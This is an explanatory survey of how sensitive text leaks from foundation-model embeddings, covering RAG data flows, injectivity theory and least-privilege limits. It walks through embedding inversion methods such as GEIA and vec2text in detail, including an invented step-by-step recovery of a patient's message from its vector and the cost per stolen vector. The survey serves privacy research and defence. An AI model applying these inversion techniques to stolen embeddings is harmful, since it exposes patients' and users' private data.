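# What sensitive information leaks from foundation model embeddings exposed through APIs

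## Embeddings, who holds them, and what an attacker can try to learn

An embedding, also called a vector, is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from an input such as a sentence, a photograph, a piece of source code or a viewing history. The model, called the encoder, returns a list of the same length for a five-word question as for a full paragraph. Many embeddings now come from foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. Elaasar and Lopes studied three text encoders in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). GTR-base, an older open model, returned 768 numbers per text, while Mistral's mistral-embed returned 1,024 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returned 1,536.

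Companies want embeddings because a computer can compare millions of them quickly. An embedding API returns the embedding of any input a customer sends, and a vector database stores embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query.

### How an encoder makes a vector

*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes how a text embedding is computed. The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A neural network, now usually a transformer, then adjusts each token's vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "cold" gets a different vector in "cold hands" than in "a bad cold". The encoder then combines these vectors into one, often by averaging them.

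Training is what makes distance meaningful. Developers feed the encoder φ pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and the one after it, along with random texts that don't. For a pair (a, b), training pushes up the quantity

P(b | a) = exp(φ(b)·φ(a)) / Σ exp(φ(x)·φ(a)),

where the sum runs over b and the random texts. This rises only when a and b score higher together than a does with the strangers. After enough pairs, related texts sit close together. Nothing in the procedure fixes what the 412th number means, and nothing in it rewards the encoder for dropping a name or a date.

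The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1. A toy encoder that outputs three numbers per text might give (3, 4, 0) for "My chest hurts on the stairs", (4, 3, 0) for "I get chest pain when I exercise" and (0, 3, 4) for "The March invoice is overdue". Each vector has length 5. The two chest messages have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, although "chest" is the only word they share. The similarity between the first chest message and the invoice message is 12/25, or 0.48. Some authors report cosine distance instead, which is one minus the similarity.

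### One message through a clinic's system

Suppose a patient types this into her clinic's portal: "Maria Keller, started sertraline for depression in March and sleep badly". The clinic answers such messages with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up stored passages by their embeddings and gives them to a language model along with the question. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, describes the standard design. Before any patient writes, the clinic cuts its documents into short passages, runs each through an encoder and stores the vectors.

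The clinic's application receives the message as plain text and sends it to an embedding API, which converts it into a vector. The API provider therefore handles both the text and the vector, and its policy determines how long it keeps them. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law or safety requires it, and stores no other state for the embeddings service. Customers who get approval can keep their content out of the logs.

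The vector then goes to the vector database, where it stays if the clinic also files the message. An outside company often runs this database. IBM Developer, a tutorial site for programmers, describes a database that stores the original text and some metadata with the vector. An intruder who copies such a database can read the message without decoding the vector.

Other designs don't store the text with the embeddings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) considers hosted services where the customer uploads only embeddings and gets back the index of the matching document. The code editor Cursor works roughly this way for users in its privacy mode. Willison (2025), a programmer who quoted Cursor's security page on his weblog, notes that the company stores embeddings and disguised file paths but keeps no code on its servers beyond a single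 request. In systems like these, turning embeddings back into text would give an intruder text that the system doesn't store.

During the search, the database software compares the message's vector with the stored ones. Encryption on disk doesn't protect the vectors at that moment because large retrieval systems end up comparing them unencrypted, as *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale* (Hussain, 2026) explains for the legal AI company Harvey. Whoever controls the machine running the search can copy them.

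Finally, the application adds the passages it found to Maria's question and sends the combined text to a language model, which generates the answer Maria receives. The model's supplier gets very sensitive text but no vector.

The API company, the database operator and the clinic's own technical staff can all access the vector, as can anyone who breaks into their systems. Elaasar and Lopes add that vectors also travel without their text through memory caches and between internal services. If the clinic ran everything on its own machines, which is the case the Datenschutzkonferenz mainly considers, the outside companies would no longer have access. If it used OpenAI's hosted vector stores, OpenAI could be both the API company and the database operator, and it keeps the contents of those stores until the customer deletes them.

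### The belief that vectors are unreadable

Much of this engineering rests on the belief that vectors are unreadable, so a company can safely store or share them where it would never put the text. Elaasar and Lopes describe this as the assumption that embeddings are "privacy-preserving by construction", since they supposedly keep the meaning and lose the wording. In Jack Morris's 2024 essay in The Gradient, *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, an engineer sees a database fill with random-seeming numbers and reasons that no customer text ever leaves the premises. IBM Developer assumes that readers will recognise the metadata and text in a store as sensitive but overlook the vector. The belief is also convenient, because a company that keeps only vectors can tell itself that it has met a data-minimisation policy.

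Hussain objects that real irreversibility is hard to achieve. Cryptographers spent decades designing hash functions whose inputs can't be recovered from their outputs, whereas developers build encoders to preserve as much structure as possible and never aimed for irreversibility. Fitzsimons (2026), in *The Emperor's New Embeddings*, extends this objection to commercial tools that disguise a model's inputs while leaving them usable for prediction.

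Cursor is more guarded in the passage that Willison quotes. The company thinks an attack on its database would be "somewhat difficult", because known methods need access to the encoder and work on short texts, but it concedes that an intruder could "learn things about the indexed codebases". The open question seems to be how much an attacker can learn, and with how much effort.

### What an attacker wants

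Someone who holds the vector of Maria Keller's message may want the message itself. Recovering it, or a close version of it, is embedding inversion. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the formal version: the encoder maps a text x to e = φ(x), and the attacker looks for a function that takes e and returns a text x̂ ≈ x. Morris and colleagues recast this as a search for the text whose own embedding lies closest to the stolen one,

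x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e).

If the similarity reaches exactly 1, they treat the original text as found. This assumes that two different texts practically never share a vector, and Morris reports in The Gradient that the experiments never produced such a collision.

An attacker often needs only one fact about a person, such as their sex or a diagnosis. Predicting such a fact from an embedding is called attribute inference. The attacker collects some embeddings for which the answer is known and trains a classifier on them. Song and Raghunathan limit their attacker to roughly 10 to 50 labelled examples per class, because they regard training on plentiful labels as ordinary machine learning and hardly an attack. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the embedding leaked anything. Someone who already knows that Maria takes sertraline can guess that she has depression without seeing the embedding.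 Researchers call this imputation, and a fair test checks whether the attack predicts better than imputation does.

Linkage means showing that two embeddings come from the same person. If Maria also posts on a health forum under a pseudonym, an attacker who can match the forum's vectors to the clinic's can attach her name to her posts without recovering any of their text.

Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in a training set or a database. If the database belongs to an eating-disorder clinic, having a record there gives away the diagnosis. Hussain describes one way a system can reveal that a document exists, which is by searching every customer's data and only afterwards filtering out what the user may not see.

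### What an attacker has

The weakest attacker has only the vector. A stronger one has black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the encoder and see its outputs but don't have its weights. Anyone with a customer account has this access to a commercial embedding API. If a model's weights are public, an attacker can download them and gain white-box access. An attacker may also have paired data, meaning inputs and the target encoder's embeddings of them. These pairs might come from a stolen backup that stored text and vectors together.

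An attacker with black-box access can cheaply collect pairs of texts and embeddings by embedding public text and keeping the results. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million 70-token documents cost $35 at 2023 prices.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares six published inversion methods and finds that each needs either encoder access or some leaked pairs. Hussain points to work by Jha and colleagues that needs neither.

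Black-box access is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know which encoder made the vector. The vector's number of dimensions is a clue, but several encoders share the same number. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify the encoder without seeing any vectors. They sent questions to a search system, looked only at which documents came back, and compared these with what each candidate encoder would return. In a test on 13 encoders, with three documents per answer, 1,249 of 7,433 machine-written questions distinguished the candidates, as did all 11 random strings they tried. The method assumes that the documents are public and that the true encoder is among the candidates.

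### Scoring an imperfect reconstruction

Exact match is the share of texts that an attack recovers word for word. Matching rules differ; Elaasar and Lopes, for instance, ignore capitalization and strip white space. Here are two invented attempts to recover Maria's message.

| Text | Exact match | BLEU | Name, drug and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Maria Keller, started sertraline for depression in March and sleep badly | | | |
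| Attempt A: Maria Keller, began sertraline for depression in May and sleep poorly | No | 32 | All right |
| Attempt B: Marta Kohler, started methotrexate for psoriasis in March and sleep badly | No | 38 | All wrong |

Both attempts fail on exact match, so a study that reported only that metric would count them as equally harmless. BLEU gives partial credit for shared runs of words. Leaving punctuation aside, 8 of the 11 single words in attempt A occur in the original, as do 5 of the 10 two-word runs, 2 of the 9 three-word runs and 1 of the 8 four-word runs. The BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of these fractions, which is 0.32, or 32 on the usual scale of 100. BLEU also penalises reconstructions that are too short. Attempt B gets every sensitive fact wrong but scores higher because it keeps a long harmless phrase intact.

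BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, even when their wording differs. It uses a language model to give each word a vector based on its context, matches each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities, so "began" gets nearly full credit for "started". In Elaasar and Lopes's experiments on prose, BERTScore stayed between 87 and 98 out of 100 while exact match ranged from 8% to 47%. They caution that the score doesn't measure recovery of sensitive facts. They also didn't compare these results with results from shuffled or missing embeddings, so some of the similarity may come from the attack model's ability to write plausible English.

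Exact match also understates what embeddings of clinical notes expose. Morris and colleagues attacked embeddings of notes that they had cut to 32 tokens and that contained fake names inserted by other researchers. The attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. Exact match gives no credit for one recovery that changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" and garbled the abbreviations, but still revealed that an infant was on a breathing tube.

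None of these scores applies when the attacker wants a yes-or-no answer. For attributes, links and membership, a common measure is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a classifier scores four patients' vectors for depression, giving 0.9 and 0.4 to the two who have it and 0.6 and 0.2 to the two who don't. It orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't account for how common the condition is, so an attack can score well and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If one patient in a hundred has the condition, and an attack catches 80% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, only about 7.5% of the people it flags have the condition.

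### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can set an upper limit on how much information a vector of a given size could hold. Such a limit can rule out a reconstruction, but it can't show that anyone knows how to carry one out. Successful experiments do show this, for the encoder and texts they cover. Failed experiments are much weaker evidence, because a better attack might recover the text from the same vectors. Morris and colleagues recovered 41% of 32-token texts word for word with fifty rounds of correction, and 92% once they let the search carry several candidate texts forward at each round.

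Studies of deployed services find problems that laboratory set-ups miss, such as a database left open to the internet. Their results can go out of date quickly because an operator can change the encoder or settings the next day. Outsiders also rarely know what happens behind the API. Provider documentation, such as OpenAI's retention table, is a statement of policy, not a measurement.

The Datenschutzkonferenz holds that a clinic needs a legal basis for putting personal data into a vector database, and that duty applies even if no one has inverted a vector from the clinic's encoder.

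## Theory: how much a vector can reveal

### Room for the text

A vector from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small has 1,536 numbers, which at 32 bits each hold 1,536 × 32 = 49,152 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, specifying one token takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so a 32-token text takes about 480 bits, or roughly 1% of the vector's capacity.

Counting bits can rule out a reconstruction only when the text is long. At 15 bits per token, a 49,152-bit vector can hold about 3,300 tokens, and it could hold more ordinary English because much of it is predictable. The messages and short passages in a clinic's database are far shorter. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues showed that one vector can carry a text of 1,568 tokens. They adjusted a single input vector until the language model Llama-3-8B reproduced the chosen text from it.

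However, they made that vector to store one particular text, while developers train search encoders to place related texts close together. An encoder that returned 1,536 zeros for every input would also fill 49,152 bits, but its output would reveal nothing about the input. Even if a vector does contain the text, it may be impossible to recover, just as an encrypted file can't be read without the key.

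Experiments on DNA show that a decoder can fail to fully recover a sequence even when the vector has ample room for it. DNA has four letters, so a sequence of 100 needs only 200 bits. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct sequences from the 1,024-number vectors of a DNA model called Nucleotide Transformer v2. They scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that needed fewer letters changed, inserted or deleted to match the original. Random guessing scores 0.34 to 0.44. The decoder averaged 0.98 on sequences of 10 letters but 0.68 on sequences of 100, although the vector had more than 160 times the room needed for the longer ones. It is unclear whether the encoder dropped the missing information or the decoder failed to find it, because the decoder was still improving when its fixed training run ended.

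A result called the data processing inequality limits what any decoder can do. Write X for the text, E for its embedding and g(E) for anything an attacker computes from the embedding. Then

I(X; g(E)) ≤ I(X; E),

where I, the mutual information, measures how many bits of uncertainty about one thing disappear, on average, once one knows the other. Decoding can't add information about the text. If an encoder gave the same vector to two messages that differed only in the patient's name, no attack on the vector could tell them apart, and a decoder that printed the right name would have guessed it. The clinic can use the inequality too. If it deletes a name before embedding a message, nobody can learn more about the name from the vector than the rest of the message gives away. But the inequality sets only an upper limit, and it leaves open how much the encoder dropped in the first place.

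### When different texts get different vectors

An encoder's operations can map many different inputs to the same output without doing so for any two texts, because an encoder only receives strings of tokens, and there are finitely many of these up to any given length. Morris argued in The Gradient that encoders certainly destroy some information, since one of their common operations replaces every negative number with zero. That operation does lose information about arbitrary numbers, but not necessarily about the texts an encoder receives. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly states that language models are invertible over real token inputs, though not over arbitrary inputs.

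Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a theorem along these lines. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. These models compute a vector called a hidden state for each token, using only that token and the ones before it. Write r(s; θ) for the last token's hidden state in the final layer when a model with weights θ reads the text s. The theorem needs these conditions:

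- The vocabulary and the maximum text length are finite.
- Every operation in the network is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series reproduces it exactly.
- The developers draw the starting weights from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and then train for a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

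for all texts up to the maximum length.

To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues fix a pair of texts and consider the weights at which the two collide. The squared distance between the hidden states, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², is real-analytic in the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With a single weight, for example, h might be (θ² − 2)², which is zero only at √2 and −√2, and a random draw from a bell curve has probability zero of hitting either. One choice of weights that separates the two texts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the texts differ before the last token, they find such weights by making an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, attend to the first mismatch. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so all the colliding weights together still have no volume. Training doesn't change this, because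 a gradient step can't squash a region of weights with volume into a set without any.

They also searched directly for collisions, meaning two texts with the same last-token state. They found none in any of their six models among 100,000 texts, which make about five billion pairs. They then took the ten texts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collision among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Kreuer and colleagues found no shared vectors in a sample of 2,000 DNA sequences, but they note that a finite search can't establish injectivity.

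Nikolaou and colleagues used the same property to build a recovery algorithm, SIPIT. The first token's hidden state depends only on that token, so an attacker can run candidate tokens through the model until one produces the stolen state, then keep that token and repeat the process for the next position. Recovering a text of T tokens takes at most T × |V| trials, where |V| is the vocabulary size, whereas guessing whole texts could take |V|^T. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2, a small model, in 28 seconds on average. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and in tests on two larger models it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

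Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a slower variant on 10-token web texts. At its most thorough setting, it recovered 97.5% of them exactly. An attacker using their method can tell which recoveries failed without seeing the originals, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch that grows over the rest of the text.

### From hidden states to API vectors

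SIPIT needs the model's weights and the hidden state of every token, but an embedding API provides neither. It returns one vector per text, so an attacker has no separate state for the first token to match before moving on to the second. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the last state alone determines the text, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the text to future work.

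Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, give some idea of how wide that gap is. They trained a small network to feed one language model's last-token state into a second model, which then wrote out the text. This recovered roughly half of the tokens in 16-token passages and a smaller share in longer ones. If the theorem's assumptions hold for these models, the state for a 16-token passage determines all 16 tokens.

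Many encoders also average their token vectors, and in many of them each token's vector depends on later words as well as earlier ones. The theorem covers neither case. A similar proof may well work for averages, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't give one. According to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, the company's API also rescales every vector to length 1, even when a customer has asked for fewer dimensions. Two texts whose raw vectors pointed in the same direction but had different lengths would then get identical embeddings.

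The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out how much rounding is safe. Let m be the smallest distance between any two vectors in a collection and d the number of dimensions. Rounding to a grid with spacing δ moves each number by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole vector by at most √d · δ/2. Two vectors can meet only if their movements together cover the distance between them, so no collision is possible as long as

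δ < m/√d.

For 1,536 dimensions, the spacing has to stay below about m/39 to guarantee that rounding causes no collisions. Coarser rounding may still cause none. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs after rounding to 4 bits.

Collisions like these might do little to protect Maria Keller. If her message had the same vector as a version that ended in "sleep poorly", an attacker couldn't tell which version she wrote but would still have her name, her drug and her diagnosis.

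### What the task label already gives away

A fair evaluation of an attribute attack compares it with imputation, which means guessing the attribute from what is already known. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. That diagnosis is the task label Y, which recipients are allowed to predict. The sensitive attribute S is whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a tube, so Y alone makes S easier to guess, even if the hospital withholds the embedding. Conditional leakage is the additional information about S that the embedding E provides. It exists if E still helps to predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

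There is a limit to how well imputation can do. Let p₁ be the share of people with the attribute who have the task label, let p₀ be the share among people without the attribute, and let β = p₁ − p₀. If β is positive, an attacker who sees only Y can do no better than to rank everyone with the label above everyone without it. Draw one person who has the attribute and one who doesn't. The ranking puts them in the right order if the first has the label and the second lacks it, which happens with probability p₁(1 − p₀). If both have the label or both lack it, the result is a tie and counts half. So

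AUROC = p₁(1 − p₀) + ½[p₁p₀ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₀)] = 1/2 + β/2.

If β is negative, the attacker reverses the ranking, so the general ceiling is 1/2 + |β|/2.

Suppose a clinic shares embeddings of patients' messages to train a model that detects depression. Of the patients who take sertraline, 80% have the depression label, compared with 20% of the others, so β, the difference between these rates, is 0.6. If we pair each patient who takes sertraline with each who doesn't, the label orders 64% of pairs correctly and ties on 32%. An attacker who knows only the label can therefore predict sertraline use with an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, without any embedding. In the X-ray collection that He and colleagues used, about 88% of images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest, so an attacker who knows only that diagnosis can predict chest tubes with an AUROC of at most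 about 0.89. An attack on those embeddings with an AUROC of 0.85 would do worse than using the diagnosis alone.

If there is no conditional leakage, the ceiling also holds for attackers who use the embeddings. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves that the embeddings leak something beyond the label, but they can also do so when the AUROC is below it. In the sertraline example, suppose the released vector were a single number, S − Y, where S is the prescription and Y is the label, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone without the labels who ranked patients by this number would get an AUROC of only 0.68, below the ceiling of 0.80. But anyone who knew a patient's label could add it to the number and recover the prescription exactly.

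He and colleagues therefore compute the AUROC separately within each group of people who share a task label, then average the results, giving more weight to groups with more pairs to compare. A result of 0.5 means that, on average, this attack found nothing beyond the label, though a stronger attack might.

### The least-privilege limit

A developer might want an embedding that serves its task and nothing else. This is an application of least privilege, the security principle that every program gets only the access it needs for its job. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the principle for machine learning and proves that it conflicts with usefulness.

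A user of a prediction service has to accept that it learns the task label, and with it whatever the label gives away. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage. In a collection of face photos, they found that the label "attractive" was correlated with perceived gender, so a service that only rates attractiveness still learns something about gender. They therefore ask only that the embedding add little to what the label reveals. An embedding satisfies their principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S that depends on the input and its label,

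P(best guess of S from E and Y is right) / P(best guess of S from Y is right) ≤ 2^γ.

They measure usefulness on the same scale, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the accuracy of a classifier using E and the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They prove that an embedding whose usefulness exceeds γ can't satisfy the principle with that γ.

If a label applies to half of all people and a classifier predicts it correctly 90% of the time, the classifier's usefulness is log₂(0.9/0.5) = log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85. For any factor below 1.8, there must then be some attribute for which the embedding improves the attacker's success rate by more than that factor over the label alone.

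The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and that every label has some chance of being right for every input. The second assumption fits subjective judgments, such as whether a face looks attractive, and labels that annotators sometimes get wrong. Suppose an encoder returns 0.55 for one face and 0.95 for another, and annotators label both as smiling. The embeddings still distinguish the borderline smile from the obvious one, even though the labels are the same.

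When the input determines the label, perfect least privilege is possible. A service that only needs to detect whether a message contains a date can receive a yes or no, which reveals nothing beyond the label. Stadler and colleagues leave open how far the conflict extends to tasks where the input rules out some labels but leaves more than one possible.

The theorem also doesn't identify which attribute leaks. It could be a diagnosis or an unimportant combination of pixels, so a developer may still be able to hide one specific attribute without making the embedding much less useful. In the experiments, however, ordinary attributes leaked. Stadler and colleagues took 12 attributes from the face photos, trained a model to predict each one, and trained attackers to predict the others from its embeddings. For every task, the embedding helped an attacker predict at least one other attribute more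 than it helped the model with its own task. For instance, embeddings from a model trained to detect smiles made it easier to predict whether annotators had labelled the person white.

Stadler and colleagues prove that any embedding with local differential privacy of strength ε, a guarantee that usually relies on random noise, also satisfies their least-privilege principle with γ = ε. The same limit therefore applies to both, although earlier researchers had hoped that least privilege would reduce usefulness less than differential privacy does.

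The principle applies only to a specified task, and a provider that sells one vector for search, classification and clustering hasn't specified one. A clinic that uses the vectors for a single purpose can specify its task and share only the model's predictions. By the data processing inequality, these predictions can't reveal more about a message than the vector does. Under the theorem's assumptions, though, useful predictions still reveal something beyond the true label.

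## Experiments that train a model to turn vectors back into text

An attacker can query an encoder to collect pairs of texts and vectors, then use them to train a second model that turns vectors back into text. In 2020, these attacks recovered individual words from a sentence. By 2023 they could recover most short passages word for word, and in 2026 researchers used the same approach to redraw whole document pages.

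### Loose words and single facts

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover the words of a sentence, but not their order, from its vector. They took 100,000 sentences from books as targets and trained their attack models on another 200,000 from the same collection. The simplest attack model decided separately, for each word in the vocabulary, whether the sentence contained it. Given vectors from BERT, a language model from Google, it found only 37% of the words in the sentences, though 90% of the words it named were correct. A better attack model picked one word at a time, taking into account the words it had already picked. It found 59% of the words, and 60% of its picks were correct. On a related model, ALBERT, it found 72% of the words, and 77% of its picks were correct.

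When Song and Raghunathan trained on 800,000 Wikipedia sentences instead of the book sentences, the ALBERT figures fell by less than three points, so the attacker didn't need training text that resembled the victim's.

Having the encoder's weights helped surprisingly little. When Song and Raghunathan used gradients to search for words whose BERT embedding matched the target, their F1 score, which combines the share of guessed words that were correct and the share of the text's words that were found, was about 1%. They raised it to 50% by training a simple map from the final vector back to the average of BERT's input word vectors, then working out which words would produce that average. The best attack that used no weights scored 60%.

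Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, found that a standard text decoder recovered nothing useful from such vectors, so they tried to infer specific facts about the text instead. In their example, a hospital sends embeddings of patients' symptom descriptions to an outside company, which builds a system that directs each patient to the right department. Someone at the company who wants to know where a patient is ill only needs to find out whether the description contained a word like "head". The researchers trained a classifier to detect this, using embeddings of texts with and without the word.

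One experiment tested whether classifiers could tell from a BERT vector if the original text contained each of ten body-part words. The classifiers were right 99.8% of the time when the attacker had medical texts similar to the patients' own, and 74.8% of the time without such texts. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Attackers can also recover parts of text that follows a fixed format. A Chinese citizen ID number has 18 characters, eight of which give the birth date. Pan and colleagues generated random ID numbers, embedded them and trained separate classifiers for the year, month and day. On 1,000 other numbers, the classifiers recovered the full birth date from 49% of vectors produced by the language model Transformer-XL, 22% from BERT and 6% from RoBERTa. Random guessing would succeed about once in 10,000 tries. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa leaked less because it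 splits text into tokens differently, but they didn't test this. RoBERTa was also much less useful than BERT for classifying DNA sequences, one of the tasks they used to measure utility.

### Writing out the sentence

Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, turned the problem into one of writing a sentence. Their method is called the generative embedding inversion attack, or GEIA. It uses GPT-2, a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. GEIA puts the stolen embedding in front of the first token, as though it were a token itself, and passes it through one extra layer of weights if it has the wrong length. For a sentence x with words w₀, w₁, … and embedding f(x), training minimises

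−Σ log P(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁).

The model is given the true earlier words during training, but in an attack it has only the embedding and the words it has written so far.

Li and colleagues tested their attack, GEIA, on five encoders, using chat messages that averaged 12 words. GEIA reached F1 scores of 53% to 63%, against 36% to 41% for the better of Song and Raghunathan's two attack models. GEIA also recovered 28% to 56% of the names of people, places and organisations, while the older models recovered less than 1%. The older models had mostly predicted words such as "the" and "to", which made up about 61% of the original messages but 87% to 96% of the words that the better model picked. Much of the apparent leakage in the older models' scores was therefore harmless.

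Li and colleagues trained another GPT-2 on the same conversations to check how much a language model could guess without the embedding. Given the first word of each message and all the earlier messages in the conversation, this model recovered about 23% of the words in the messages, compared with 60% to 72% for GEIA.

GEIA tended to get the topic right but lose the specifics. One test question asked for the population of Fresno, and seven of ten attempts failed to name Fresno, most of them asking about "the city" instead. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, which contain many more names than chat does, GEIA recovered only 15% to 18% of the names.

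### How vec2text corrects its own drafts

GEIA does not check the sentence it generates against the stolen vector. An attacker with black-box access to the embedding model can do this by embedding the sentence and comparing the two vectors. Morris and colleagues built their method, vec2text, around this check.

Morris and colleagues' method uses two models, an inverter and a corrector, each with about 235 million weights. The inverter drafts a text from its vector. For the encoder GTR-base, they trained it to reconstruct five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens, from their vectors. They then used the inverter to draft its training texts, embedded the drafts, and trained the corrector to turn each draft into the original. The corrector receives the target vector e, the draft's vector ê, the difference e − ê, and the draft text. A small network converts each of the three vectors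 into 16 pseudo-words, which a model built to read text can process. With a 32-token draft, the corrector reads 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 positions.

In this invented example, an attacker has stolen the vector of Maria Keller's message to her clinic, "Maria Keller, started sertraline for depression in March and sleep badly". The encoder returns only three numbers, and the stolen vector is e = (0.60, 0.64, 0.48).

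1. The inverter reads e and writes "Marta Keller began antidepressants in spring and is always tired".
2. The attacker sends this draft to the embedding API and gets back ê = (0.80, 0.36, 0.48). Its cosine similarity to e is 0.94, and the difference e − ê is (−0.20, 0.28, 0).
3. The corrector reads the two vectors, the difference and the draft, and writes "Maria Keller, started sertraline for anxiety in March and sleep badly".
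4. The attacker embeds the new draft and gets (0.60, 0.48, 0.64). The similarity is now 0.97 and the difference is (0, 0.16, −0.16).
5. The corrector changes "anxiety" to "depression". The new draft's vector equals e, the similarity is 1, and the attacker stops.

The corrector trained on millions of drafts paired with their originals and learned which changes in wording go with which differences between vectors. None of the three numbers stands for the diagnosis.

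In one run, the target was a Wikipedia sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass. The first draft had a similarity of 0.85 and gave the wrong birth date and town. The second reached 0.99 but still had the wrong day and town. The third differed from the original by one comma, and the fourth was identical.

The strongest version of vec2text keeps several drafts at a time, because a search that keeps only one can get stuck. With eight drafts, the corrector writes eight revisions of each, the attacker embeds all 64, and the eight closest to the target go into the next round. Fifty rounds take 3,200 embeddings, or about 102,000 tokens for a 32-token text. At the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues cite for OpenAI's API, that costs about one cent per stolen vector.

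### What vec2text recovered

Morris and colleagues trained separate models for GTR-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The table gives results for text similar to each model's training data.

| Encoder and text | Average length in tokens | Exact match, inverter alone | Exact match, 50 rounds with several drafts | F1 on tokens, 50 rounds with several drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 0% | 92% | 99% |
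| ada-002, web passages | 32 | 0% | 61% | 96% |
| ada-002, web passages | 81 | 0.6% | 8% | 84% |

Exact recovery collapses as the text gets longer, but the attack still finds most of the words.

The gain came from re-embedding the draft. Morris and colleagues trained another corrector without giving it the draft's vector. After 50 rounds with a single draft, it recovered 4% of 32-token texts exactly, while the corrector given the vector recovered 52%. The quality of the first draft hardly mattered. Starting from random tokens, the corrector recovered 50% of the texts in 20 rounds, compared with 52% when it started from the inverter's draft.

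They also tested the attack on text collections it hadn't trained on. It exactly recovered 66% of questions from the website Quora, which average 16 tokens. On news texts of 128 tokens, its BLEU score was 14.5 out of 100. Most of that decline is due to length, but unfamiliar text also lowers the score. The attack's BLEU score was 60 on web passages averaging 72 tokens, the kind of text it had trained on, and 45 on a fact-checking collection with almost the same average length.

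Morris and colleagues used the model trained on Wikipedia to attack the clinical notes, each of which contained at least one name. It recovered 94% of first names, 95% of surnames and, after correction, 89% of full names. The inverter alone recovered 11% of full names. The attack recovered common words in the notes, such as "arrived" and "transferred", better than specific medical terms such as "hypoxic".

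In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, researchers in Amsterdam reran the attack with the published weights and recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages, compared with 92% originally. This confirms that the released model works as described, though they didn't train a new one. On unfamiliar text, their scores were often lower than those Morris and colleagues had reported, such as a BLEU score of 9 instead of 23 on the biomedical collection BioASQ. They suspect that the original experiments used model versions that were never released, and note that some of the original samples had only 90 texts.

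They also embedded passwords from a 2015 leak, which carry little meaning for an encoder to preserve. Without special training for passwords, the ada-002 model recovered 36% of the easy ones, typically a name or word followed by a digit or two, and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR-base model recovered none, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Pairs, a known encoder and short texts

These results apply to an attacker with millions of training pairs. Each encoder needed its own inverter and corrector, and the slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors. That much computing is a small expense for a criminal group or a rival company, but we can't tell from these experiments what an attacker with a few hundred leaked pairs could do.

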